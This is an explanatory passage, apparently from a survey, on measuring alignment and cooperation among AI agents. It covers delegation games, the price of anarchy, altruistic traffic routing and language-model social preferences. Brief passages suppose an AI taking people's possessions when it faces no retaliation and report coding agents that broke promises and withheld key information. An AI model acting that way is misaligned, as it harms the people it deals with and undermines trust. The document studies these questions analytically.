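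If both travellers claim 100, each gets 100. But a traveller who expects the other to claim 100 can get 101 by claiming 99. The other then does better by claiming 98, and the same reasoning continues down to 2, the only equilibrium. If the highest permitted claim is 1,000, collective alignment rises to 0.99, but the travellers still end with 2 each, because every choice depends on the small amounts over which their objectives differ.

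### How agents weigh different people

If every agent has its principal's preferences, makes no mistakes, and cooperates perfectly with the others, the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. It may still not maximise the principals' welfare.

The rescaled prisoner's dilemma from the opening section has this problem. The principals have the usual payoffs, but the row agent counts its principal's payoffs at ten times their value. This leaves its preferences unchanged, so its individual alignment is 1. But agents that maximise the sum of their own payoffs now choose the outcome in which the row agent defects and the column agent cooperates. The principals get 5 and 0 instead of 3 each, so their total falls from 6 to 5. The outcome is still efficient, since every alternative gives the row principal less.

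Fully aligned, capable and cooperative agents maximise the principals' welfare if the ratio $r_i = \hat m_i / m_i$ of the size of each principal's payoffs to the size of its agent's is the same for everyone. In the car example, the ratios are unequal, at 0.33 and 0.98. Sourbut and colleagues simulated 100,000 games with fixed ratios and found that when the ratios were unequal, principals could lose welfare even with no misalignment and no shortfall in the agents' own welfare.

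When agents settle on one efficient outcome over another, they act as if they had given each person some weight, even if nobody chose these weights deliberately. The weights can come from the principals' instructions, exchange rates between goods, or what each agent can produce with the same resources.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models asked to divide goods between people rarely chose the division with the least inequality. They put efficiency first unless the task explicitly called for fairness. Giving a model a persona that cared about a particular kind of fairness did not make its choices consistently fair in that sense. Such a model may suit a system objective that adds up payoffs, but not one that gives priority to whoever has least.

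### Simulations and estimates

To see how the measures work together, Sourbut and colleagues varied one at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes and averaged the principals' welfare over the outcomes that the agents' capabilities allowed. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. Disagreement among the principals limited how much welfare they could reach, even under otherwise ideal conditions.

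Further simulations used games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and fixed the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The overall pattern held, but the bound was looser in larger games and when those measures were lower. Random games are also an easy test because their payoffs have no particular structure. Average results from them are weak evidence about games like the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where every agent's incentives lead away from the best result.

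An observer rarely knows the whole game. Sourbut and colleagues tested how well the measures can be estimated from a sample of outcomes and their payoffs, in 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. A random sample of payoffs usually gives a fair idea of how far two objectives agree, but capability depends on how the result compares with alternatives the agents may never have chosen.

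If payoffs are never negative, the lowest welfare observed divided by the highest gives an upper limit on collective capability. But if the four agents in the public goods game never contribute, their average payoff is always 1, so the lowest and highest welfare are equal. The limit is then 1, the highest value possible, although their collective capability is zero.

### Unequal ability in practice

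Differences in agents' ability had financial consequences in *Project Deal* (2026), a market that Anthropic ran among 69 employees. Each employee received a $100 budget and told a Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated for them without further human involvement. In two of four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

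People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave those instructions.

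Each person's instructions were the same in all the markets, so the gap most likely reflects ability, although the two models may also differ in how readily they make concessions. The people affected hardly noticed the gap, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

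In simulated consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 percent more than when both sides had strong agents. A higher price moves money from buyer to seller without changing their total payoff. Average welfare therefore does not reflect this harm unless the weak agent also fails to close deals that would have benefited both sides.

Collective ability is separate from skill at a task. *CooperBench* (2026) studied failures among cooperating coding agents and found that letting them communicate did not by itself improve coordination. Agents failed to pass on key information, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) removes the conflict of interest by letting agents send others useful information without losing anything themselves. If such a group does badly, neither selfish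 incentives nor the difficulty of the game can explain it.

High ability can also make up for some misalignment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers one principal who is unsure of an agent's values and skill. The principal can rationally delegate a particular type of problem to a moderately misaligned agent if the agent judges the facts more accurately than the principal or has more options. This reasoning is harder to apply when there are several principals, because a more capable agent may use its advantage against the other people in the game.

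### Shared agents and principals who act

The assumption of one agent per principal does not always hold. In the systems that Rauba and colleagues describe, one principal supervises many sub-agents. In other systems, several people share an agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects some agents to represent individuals and others to represent groups, while others may operate independently and follow values that society broadly agrees on.

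An agent with several principals has no single individual alignment score, because its principals may disagree. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a separate utility function and level of authority, and tests whether one agent follows explicit rules for combining them. In one scenario, users with higher authority always take precedence. Another restricts certain resources to authorised users, and a third weighs everyone equally. The tests cover whether the agent obeys preset weights, and the paper leaves weights that differ between people or tasks to future work.

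Principals may also keep some decisions for themselves. In the negotiation experiment of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), the AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own. But when the AI served as an adviser or coach, participants changed or ignored its suggestions and largely returned to the trades that people make unaided. An AI with the same underlying ability did better as a delegate, because nobody filtered its proposals. When principals can change or reject an agent's suggestions, measuring the agent alone would overestimate what they get.

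Delegation can also help cooperation by stopping people from changing their decisions during a game. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments, including public goods games, in which people cooperated more when they delegated to autonomous agents. It suggests that delegation works as a commitment, since participants cannot react emotionally to others' moves. But in one set of experiments on a shared risk, participants' gains were very unequal, and most said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

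Sourbut and colleagues' games are also small and last for a single round. Their formulas require a payoff for every outcome, and a public goods game with 20 agents has more than a million outcomes. When agents act repeatedly, each outcome is a sequence of events, so the number of outcomes grows much faster. Calculating the scores also requires the payoffs of both agents and principals, and nobody can simply look up the payoffs of a trained language model.

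## When partial agreement makes the system worse

The price of anarchy measures how much a system loses when its agents pursue separate objectives. It is the ratio of the highest achievable welfare to the welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium. In the four-agent public goods game, the best welfare is 8 and the only equilibrium gives 4, so the price of anarchy is 8/4 = 2. When outcomes are measured as costs, such as travel times, the ratio is the worst equilibrium cost divided by the lowest possible cost, so 1 means no loss under either definition. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. In the stag hunt from the opening section, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33.

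### Loss and overlap

The price of anarchy depends on how much is at stake when agents fail to cooperate, and this can grow as their objectives come closer together. The next table varies the multiplier in the four-agent public goods game:

| Multiplier | Correlation of one agent's payoff with welfare | Selfishness level | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
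| 3 | 0.76 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 3.9 | 0.86 | 0.009 | 3.9 |
| 4.1 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |

As the multiplier rises, overlap increases steadily by both measures. Until the multiplier passes 4, the loss increases too, because nobody contributes and the group forgoes more. Above 4, agents gain by contributing, and the loss disappears.

Full overlap doesn't guarantee a price of anarchy of 1 either, since stag hunters who share everything equally may still both hunt hares.

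The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the public goods game changes no incentive, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 48/44, or 1.09. *ALIGN* (2026), which applies the price of anarchy to systems of language-model agents, also defines an additive version, the difference between the best welfare and the worst equilibrium welfare. That difference is 4 before and after the change.

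### From limited misalignment to guaranteed performance

Limiting how far each agent's objective departs from the system's can still guarantee a minimum level of system performance. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) derives such guarantees for agents that take turns in random order, each switching to its best response. If their objectives differ, the agents may keep switching forever, as in matching pennies. A sink equilibrium describes their long-run behaviour by giving a set of joint actions that the process never leaves once it enters, and the share of time it spends on each.

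Let $U_i$ be agent $i$'s objective and $W$ the system objective. A game is β-arithmetically misaligned if, for every agent and every joint action $a$,

$$|U_i(a) - W(a)| \le \beta\, W(a).$$

In a β-geometrically misaligned game, the limit applies to the ratio of the two objectives instead of their difference:

$$(1-\beta)\,W(a) \;\le\; U_i(a) \;\le\; \frac{W(a)}{1-\beta}.$$

The guarantees also need two numbers, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, that describe how agents would do if they all shared the system objective. If $a^*$ is the best joint action, these numbers must satisfy

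$$\sum_i \big[W(a) - W(a_i^*, a_{-i})\big] \le \mu W(a) - \lambda W(a^*)$$

for every $a$. The left side adds up the welfare lost if each agent, one at a time, switched to its part in the best joint action. Agents that fully agree with the system objective always achieve at least $\lambda/\mu$ of the best welfare. In one of the paper's examples, robots choose which parts of a region to monitor. There, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 2, so even full agreement guarantees only half of the best result.

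For agents that don't fully agree, average welfare in any sink equilibrium is at least the following share of the best:

$$\frac{\lambda - 4\beta n}{\mu} \;\;\text{(arithmetic)}, \qquad \frac{(1-\beta)^2\lambda}{(1-\beta)^2\mu + \big[1-(1-\beta)^2\big]n} \;\;\text{(geometric)}.$$

The paper's theorem omits the factor $(1-\beta)^2$ from the numerator of the geometric bound, but the factor appears in the last line of the proof. Without it, the formula would imply that a single agent with any objective achieves the best possible result.

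In the public goods game, with the average payoff as the system objective, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 1. If a designer gave the agents rewards within β of that average in every outcome, the guarantees would be:

| β | 4 agents, arithmetic | 4 agents, geometric | 100 agents, arithmetic | 100 agents, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 92% | 0% | 33% |
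| 0.05 | 20% | 70% | 0% | 8% |

The guarantees shrink quickly as agents are added. Konda and colleagues acknowledge this and call their bounds conservative, because the proof assumes the largest permitted disagreement at every step. In the four-agent game, the selfish payoffs have a β of 0.6 under both definitions, since a lone contributor gets 0.5 when the average payoff is 1.25. At that β, the arithmetic bound guarantees nothing and the geometric bound guarantees about 5 percent, but the agents achieve 50 percent. Difference rewards lead to the best result, although neither bound guarantees anything for them. Their β is 1 because a non-contributor gets nothing however high welfare is.

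Agents can be misaligned in this way without being selfish. The monitoring robots share the goal of covering the most valuable areas, but each has its own noisy estimate of each area's value. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) studies a simplified mathematical model of two language-model agents that take turns improving a shared solution. The agents settle on a result that is wrong for both. The size of the error depends on how far their objectives differ and on the directions in which each agent's prompt makes it adjust the solution most strongly.

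### When everyone is partly altruistic

These guarantees get better as β falls, which suggests that more agreement should never do harm. Congestion games are the main source of counterexamples. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and each resource becomes slower or more expensive as more players use it. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study players who each minimise

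$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{own cost} + \alpha\times\text{total cost}.$$

An α of 0 means complete selfishness, and an α of 1 means that every player shares the system objective. If delays grow linearly with use, the price of anarchy over all such games is

$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha},$$

a formula the paper credits to Caragiannis and colleagues. It rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 for complete altruists.

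The paper uses an example with three drivers to show that the formula is exact, and the same example shows how altruism can preserve a bad arrangement. The version for complete altruists has three main roads, each with a delay of twice its number of users, and three side roads, each with a delay equal to its number of users. In the best arrangement, each driver has one main road and one side road to themselves, for a delay of 2 + 1 = 3 each and a total of 9. Each driver also has an alternative route over two main roads and one side road. If all three take their alternative routes, each main road carries two drivers, so each driver's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27.

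A selfish driver would leave this arrangement, because its delay would fall from 9 to 8 if it alone returned to its short route. The switch would also raise another driver's delay from 9 to 10, so the total would stay at 27. A complete altruist therefore has no reason to switch, and the total delay remains three times the lowest possible.

The effect is larger when players share the cost of what they use. Suppose four players each choose between a facility that costs 1 and one that costs 8, and the users of each facility split its cost equally. If all four use the expensive one, each pays 2. A selfish player would switch to the cheap facility and pay 1. But the other three would still be using the expensive one, so the total cost would rise from 8 to 9. At α = 0.5, the player's saving of 1 and the group's loss of 1 cancel out, so the player has no reason to switch. For $n$ players, the worst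 ratio in these games is $n/(1-\alpha)$. With four players, it is 4 if they are selfish and 8 at α = 0.5, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

Chen and colleagues prove, however, that the price of stability in linear congestion games, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, is at most $2/(1+\alpha)$. This bound falls from 2 to 1 as altruism $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Altruists are content to stay in more arrangements, some better and some worse, so whether altruism helps can depend on where the players start and how they coordinate.

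Altruism also improves the worst case in simpler games where each player chooses one resource from the same list. With linear delays, the price of anarchy is $4/(3+\alpha)$, which falls from 1.33 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. If instead a fraction α of the players are complete altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most $(4-2\alpha)/(3-\alpha)$, or 1.2 for an even split. These results cover only equilibria in which players don't randomise. If four players each pick one of four identical roads at random, the expected total delay is 7 instead of the best possible 4, and picking at random is an equilibrium at every level of altruism.

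Partial agreement also does no harm in the public goods game. The price of anarchy stays at 2 until α reaches one third, which is equivalent to the game's selfishness level, and then drops to 1.

### A mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers

With self-driving cars, some drivers might instead adopt the system objective completely while the others remain selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) models traffic as a continuous flow in which each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. A selfish driver minimises its own travel time, while an altruistic driver minimises that time plus the delay it adds for everyone else on the same roads.

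Brown measures the harm with the perversity index, the total travel time with altruists present divided by the total if everyone were selfish. The index compares a mixed population with a selfish one, whereas the price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with the best possible outcome. If travel times are polynomials of degree at most $p$ in the amount of traffic, and a share $r$ of drivers is altruistic, the highest possible index is

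$$1 + p\,\min(r,\, 1-r).$$

The harm is greatest when exactly half the drivers are altruistic, and it disappears when none or all of them are. With linear travel times, the index can reach 1.5, while the price of anarchy for selfish drivers is at most 4/3. Traffic engineers often use formulas in which travel time depends on the fourth power of traffic. With those formulas, the index can reach 3, while the price of anarchy is at most about 2.15.

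The following network reaches the limit of 1.5. Half of the cars belong to a fleet that may use only roads 1 and 2, and the other half belong to commuters who may use all three. The share of all traffic on road 2 is $x$.

| Road | Travel time | Users if everyone is selfish | Users if the fleet is altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Nobody | Fleet |
| 2 | 2$x$ | Fleet | Commuters |
| 3 | 1 | Commuters | Nobody |
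| Average travel time | | 1 | 1.5 |

If everyone is selfish, the fleet fills road 2 until it takes as long as road 3, and every trip takes 1. No arrangement allowed by the fleet's restriction gives a lower average trip time.

Now suppose the fleet becomes altruistic. A fleet car on road 2 has a travel time of 1 and adds a combined 1 to everyone else's, for a total of 2. On road 1 its trip would take 2 but delay nobody, so it is willing to move there. As the fleet leaves road 2, commuters switch over from road 3 until road 2 is as slow as before. The fleet's trips now take twice as long, and the commuters' trips are no faster.

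In this version the altruists are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, so the original arrangement remains an equilibrium. If road 1 takes 1.9 instead of 2, the tie disappears. In the only equilibrium, the fleet then uses road 1 and the average travel time is 1.45.

The fleet's objective agrees perfectly with the system's, so its degree of factoredness is 1. But that measure holds all other drivers fixed, and here they respond to what the fleet does. The fleet's sacrifice would have helped if the commuters had stayed on road 3.

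### When altruism cannot increase congestion

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that, under its conditions, turning selfish drivers into altruists never increases total travel time, even if only a few drivers change.

The two papers share most of their assumptions. Both use series-parallel networks, which consist of smaller networks joined end to end or side by side, and in both every driver is either completely selfish or completely altruistic. Brown allows any convex travel times, meaning that each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before. Hill and Brown require polynomials without negative coefficients, but the three-road example meets that condition too. The difference that matters is which routes drivers may take:

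| | Brown (2020) | Hill and Brown (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Routes open to altruists and selfish drivers | May differ | Must be the same |
| Routes through the network | Some may be closed | All must be open |

If the fleet in the example may also use road 3, the harm disappears. Altruists then prefer road 3, which takes 1 and delays nobody, to road 1, which takes 2. The average travel time stays at 1 when half the drivers are altruistic. It begins to fall once altruists are in the majority and reaches its lowest value, 0.875, when they are three quarters of the traffic.

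Partial altruism can increase total travel time even when all drivers have the same routes, if some routes are closed. Hill and Brown describe a network in which drivers can take a direct road, or they can choose one of two roads for the first half of the trip and one of two for the second. One of the four combinations is closed to everybody. With two units of traffic, the total travel time is 4 if everyone is selfish and 5 if half of the drivers are altruistic. The closed combination makes the network behave like the one in Braess's paradox, in which opening an extra road slows everyone down.

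Partial agreement can also do harm when every route is open to everyone, if the network is not series-parallel. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) simulates a network with a cross-link between two routes and a separate direct road. In one version, total travel time generally fell as the share of altruistic vehicles grew. In another, with a different travel time on the direct road, the total rose until about 5 percent of vehicles were altruistic.

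They also identify networks in which altruism makes no difference. If travel times have the form $kx^m + b$, where $m$ is the same for every road, an altruist multiplies the congestion part $kx^m$ by $m+1$ and counts the fixed part $b$ once. When all routes take equally long on empty roads, their fixed parts add up to the same total, so altruists and selfish drivers rank the routes in the same order.

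### Anticipating how others will respond

Yi and Wei prove that, with convex travel times, a central controller coordinating the altruistic vehicles reaches the same equilibria as separate altruists if it takes the selfish drivers' routes as given. The harm can therefore persist under central control. In the three-road example, the fleet could move together and still end up on road 1.

The result changes if the controller can commit to its routes first and predict how commuters will respond. In the example, it would foresee that commuters would fill any space the fleet freed on road 2, so it would leave the fleet there. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of highway where cars joining the road cross paths with cars leaving it. The autonomous vehicles choose lanes first to minimise total delay, and selfish human drivers then respond. A larger share of autonomous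 vehicles never increases the delay, which stays constant over long ranges and falls only when the share passes certain thresholds.

A controller in this position can always make some of its vehicles drive as selfish humans would, so adding vehicles cannot make its best plan worse. The controller needs an accurate model of the human drivers, and an altruist that considers only its own effect on traffic has no such model. The fleet in the three-road example therefore had the right objective but chose its routes without considering how others would react.

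### Harm outside traffic

Altruists can also do harm when nobody reacts to them. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, consider large populations whose members meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. If a share $u$ of the population cooperates, average welfare is

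$$W = 18u^2 - 17u + 20.$$

Welfare is 20 if everyone defects and 21 if everyone cooperates, but it falls to about 16 when 47 percent cooperate. If half the population is altruistic and cooperates while the selfish half defects, welfare is 16, which is 20 percent lower than if everyone defected. The altruists could raise welfare back to 20 by all defecting together, but none of them has a reason to defect alone, because one fewer cooperator would lower welfare further.

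Hill and colleagues prove that altruism can lower welfare in this class of games only if welfare is a convex function of the share of players who cooperate, as it is here, and there are enough altruists. Convexity means that each additional cooperator does more good, or less harm, than the one before. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, each additional cooperator does less good than the one before, so altruists cannot lower welfare. They cannot lower it in the public goods game either, because every contribution adds the same amount.

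### Worst cases and typical results

The price of anarchy and the perversity index usually describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a large class. The limits of 3 for altruists in linear congestion games and 1.5 for mixed traffic come from networks that researchers built to reach them. The figures of 1.5 and 4/3 also come from different networks. In the three-road example, selfish drivers do as well as they would under the best arrangement open to them, so the harm from altruism there does not add to a loss from selfishness.

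Average losses can be far smaller than worst-case losses. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) tested games in which two agents choose paths through a network and can cooperate along the way. At three densities of cooperation opportunities, the worst equilibrium fell short of the best joint plan by an average of 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Such an average depends on how the researchers generated the games, just as a worst case depends on which games the class allows. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, for example, selfish agents lose half of the achievable welfare every time.

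A designer who knows the network can check directly whether a few altruists would make traffic worse. For linear travel times, Yi and Wei give a test that applies when altruists would all move to one route that selfish drivers avoid. The test adds the extra travel time the altruists accept to the resulting change in travel time for everyone else. If the sum is positive, a small number of altruists will make traffic worse.

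## Estimating agreement from what an agent does

Sourbut and colleagues estimate alignment from known payoffs. An observer who has only a record of an agent's choices must either score those choices directly or infer an objective from them.

### Scoring a choice by its effect on another player

In 2021, AI safety researchers discussed how to measure the alignment of two players, A and B, who each have two actions. Games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total should score lowest, and common-payoff games should score highest. Doubling one player's payoffs, or adding 3 to all of them, should not change the score. The score need not be symmetric, since A may always cooperate with a B that always defects.

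The answer that the questioner accepted came from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Let $\alpha$ be A's strategy, $\beta$ B's strategy and $u_A$ A's expected payoff. B's alignment with A is

$$a_{B/A}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{u_A(\alpha,\beta) - \min_{\beta'} u_A(\alpha,\beta')}{\max_{\beta'} u_A(\alpha,\beta') - \min_{\beta'} u_A(\alpha,\beta')},$$

where $\beta'$ runs over everything B could have done. B scores 0 for the choice that is worst for A and 1 for the choice that is best for A. Individual capability in delegation games uses the same scale, but it measures how well an agent's choice serves the agent itself.

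In the prisoner's dilemma, if A cooperates, A gets 3 if B cooperates and 0 if B defects, so B's defection scores (0 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 0. If A defects, A gets 5 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, so B's defection scores (1 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0. B's cooperation scores 1 in both cases. So when A cooperates and B defects, A's alignment with B is 1 and B's alignment with A is 0. A correlation cannot show this difference. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 30 percent of the time scores 0.3 with respect to any other agent and to welfare.

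The formula does not include B's own payoffs. To measure B's incentives instead of its conduct, one can assume that B plays a best response. B then scores 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in any common-payoff game where its choice matters to A. However, a small change in the game can move the score from 0 to 1. A selfish agent in the public goods game scores 0 when the multiplier is 3.9 and 1 when it is 4.1.

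If B cannot affect A, the formula divides zero by zero. This happens in the opening section's stag hunt when A hunts hares, because A gets 3 whatever B does. It also happens in matching pennies when A randomises evenly, because A then wins half the time against any opponent. Kosoy suggested letting B choose after seeing A's move. In matching pennies, a selfish B would then always win and score 0.

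### Scoring the joint result

Jonas Moss proposed a coefficient that scores both players together. If $W$ is the sum of their expected payoffs and $W_{\min}$ the lowest possible sum, the coefficient is

$$\frac{W - W_{\min}}{\max u_A + \max u_B - W_{\min}}.$$

The top of this scale is the sum of each player's highest payoff in the game, even if the players can't both get those payoffs at once. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 5 + 5 = 10, and the lowest total payoff is 2. Mutual cooperation therefore scores 0.5, a lone defection 0.375 and mutual defection 0. Zero-sum games score 0 however the players act, unless each player's payoff is the same in every outcome.

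One objection was that the measure gives the pair a single score, so the cooperator and the defector who exploits it both get 0.375. Another was that mutual cooperation should score 1, because neither player could do more for the other. Moss replied that full alignment requires both players to be as satisfied as possible at the same time, which is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma. Using the highest achievable total as the top of the scale would raise mutual cooperation to 1. But in a zero-sum game the highest and lowest totals are equal, and Moss's convention for that case would give those games a score of 1 too.

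The coefficient also depends on the units of the payoffs. If the row player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, mutual cooperation scores 0.56, while the outcome in which the row player exploits a cooperator scores 0.9. This violates the requirement that rescaling one player's payoffs make no difference.

A related proposal divides the shortfall in welfare into misalignment and failure to coordinate. In the four-agent public goods game, the agents' highest individual payoffs add up to 10, the best achievable welfare is 8 and welfare in equilibrium is 4. The proposal counts the gap between 10 and 8 as misalignment, since it comes from the payoffs and no behaviour can close it, and the gap between 8 and 4 as a failure to coordinate. But the agents fail to coordinate because each gains by keeping its unit, so the proposal classifies most of the damage from conflicting incentives as a coordination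 failure.

### Payoffs or conduct

Some participants in the 2021 discussion objected to any score based on conduct. In standard game theory, a player's payoffs already reflect everything the player cares about, including the other player's welfare. On this view, the payoffs determine how far two players agree, and someone who prefers to hunt hares even when the partner is sure to hunt the stag is not playing a stag hunt. One critic added that a single action can be good or bad for A, but calling B aligned means B tends to act in ways that are good for A across many situations.

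The other side replied that payoffs do not determine what players do. Two partners with the same payoffs may respond differently to a stag hunter, and only one of them may be worth hunting with. Language models do behave differently when given the same stated payoffs. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. This does not settle the dispute, because the models may have valued those payoffs differently.

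Strategic cooperation is a harder problem for scores based on conduct. When the public goods game is likely enough to continue, purely selfish agents may contribute in every round to avoid losing the others' contributions, and each then scores 1 on Kosoy's measure. In a round they know is the last, they keep their units and score 0, although their objectives haven't changed.

In another example, an AI can take a person's possessions without fear of retaliation. It takes them and scores 0. The person then becomes equally powerful, and both follow a decision theory under which similar agents cooperate. The AI now leaves the person alone and scores 1, but only the balance of power has changed. The score correctly describes how the AI treats the person in each case, but it would be a poor basis for trusting the AI with more power.

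Part of the disagreement is about what the numbers in a payoff table mean. If they are utilities, the table is enough to tell how far the players' objectives agree. If they are dollars or points, as in most experiments, an observer still has to find out how much each player values the other's payoff.

### Social value orientation

A choice puts a limit on that value. If an agent in the public goods game has no strategic motive and makes no mistake, it must value another agent's payoff at one third of its own or more if it contributes its unit, and value that payoff at one third or less if it keeps the unit. Choices with different gains and losses narrow the range.

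Experimenters exclude strategic motives by using tasks in which the other person cannot respond. In the dictator game, for example, one person divides a sum and the other must accept the division. As *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) explains, any amount given then reflects non-strategic motives such as generosity or fairness.

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure of the weight a person gives to others' outcomes, based on several such choices. In its most common version, the Slider Measure, a person answers six questions, each with nine ways to allocate points to themselves and another person. One question ranges from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse. Another fixes one's own points at 85 and lets the other's vary from 85 to 15. If $\bar s$ and $\bar o$ are the average points for oneself and the other, the score is the angle

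$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar o - 50}{\bar s - 50}\right).$$

Angles above 57.15 degrees count as altruistic, those from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, those from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, and those below −12.04 as competitive. Someone who maximises their own points, and breaks ties in the other person's favour, scores about 8 degrees. Someone who always chooses the most equal split scores 37, and someone who maximises the total can score 41, so people with different objectives can have similar scores.

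The angle is also only a rough measure of how much an agent values others' points. An agent that values another's points at 0.1 of its own and one that values them at 0.35 would make the same choice in each of the six questions, so both would score 8 degrees. But only the second would contribute in the public goods game, where the threshold for contributing is one third.

### Testing language models for social preferences

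In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the six questions to eight language models. The scores depended on the wording. GPT-5.4, for example, scored as self-interested when asked to choose for itself and as prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice. Reversing the order of the nine options also changed the scores.

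The scores did not predict how the models played the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns, and the pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can either pass or end the game by taking 75 percent of the pot and leaving the rest to the other player. If both always pass, they get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in another.

Saponara and colleagues then gave the models a particular person's six answers, described either as the model's own or as those of the participant whose choices it was predicting. More prosocial answers generally made the models less likely to take the pot. The average gap between the models' choices and those of human players fell by 25 percent in the first version and 36 percent in the second. In the first version, however, all but two of the models were still further from human behaviour than a player choosing at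 random. The models could apply a description of someone's preferences to a new game, but the test did not show that they had stable preferences of their own.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) likewise assigned SVO angles to model players in a game about a shared habitat. Players with low angles rejected more trades, and those with the highest angles used noticeably fewer cards that damaged the habitat. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models preferred equal splits in allocation games, and estimated that they were more averse to inequality than people usually are. But changes such as leaving the social context out of the prompt altered these preferences.

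### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent that chooses imperfectly can look more or less altruistic than it is. A common way to model this is the Boltzmann rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain. If $w$ is an agent's weight on each of the others and $\beta$ the precision of its choices, the probability that it contributes in the public goods game is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1.5w-0.5)}}.$$

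The next table compares two agents, one selfish but imprecise and the other partly altruistic and more precise:

| Weight on each other agent | Precision | Contributes at multiplier 2 | Contributes at multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 38% | 62% |

With a multiplier of 2, no amount of data on how often the two agents contribute would distinguish them. Changing the multiplier does distinguish them, provided that the Boltzmann rule describes both agents correctly.

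*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies the same principle on a larger scale. It estimates the weights an agent places on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, it estimates the agent's precision, short-sightedness, tendency to repeat earlier actions and rate of random choices. An agent might contribute little because it has little concern for others, but also because its planning is limited or it discounts future benefits.

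They tested three models on 15 allocation tasks and on three two-player games, each with 500 scenarios. One was a public goods game, one required contributions to prevent a shared loss, and one involved harvesting a common resource. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their own and the partner's payoff about equally in the allocation tasks. In the games, the weight they gave the partner's payoff was close to zero.

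Poor planning cannot fully explain the difference, because the difference persisted in the last round, when there was no future to plan for. In the shared-loss and harvesting games, partners still often did well, since a selfish player also gains by preventing the loss or by not crowding the resource. Scoring a player only by what happened to the partner could therefore make self-interest look like concern for the partner.

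When the prompt told the models what to value, the correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the shared-loss game, but only 0.423 in the harvesting game.

Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. Observing an agent in one strategic setting may therefore be a better guide to its behaviour in another than a questionnaire is. Abels and colleagues used short games with scripted partners whose rules the models knew, and they tested only one wording of each game. They acknowledge that different combinations of preferences and errors could explain the same choices.

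### Broken promises

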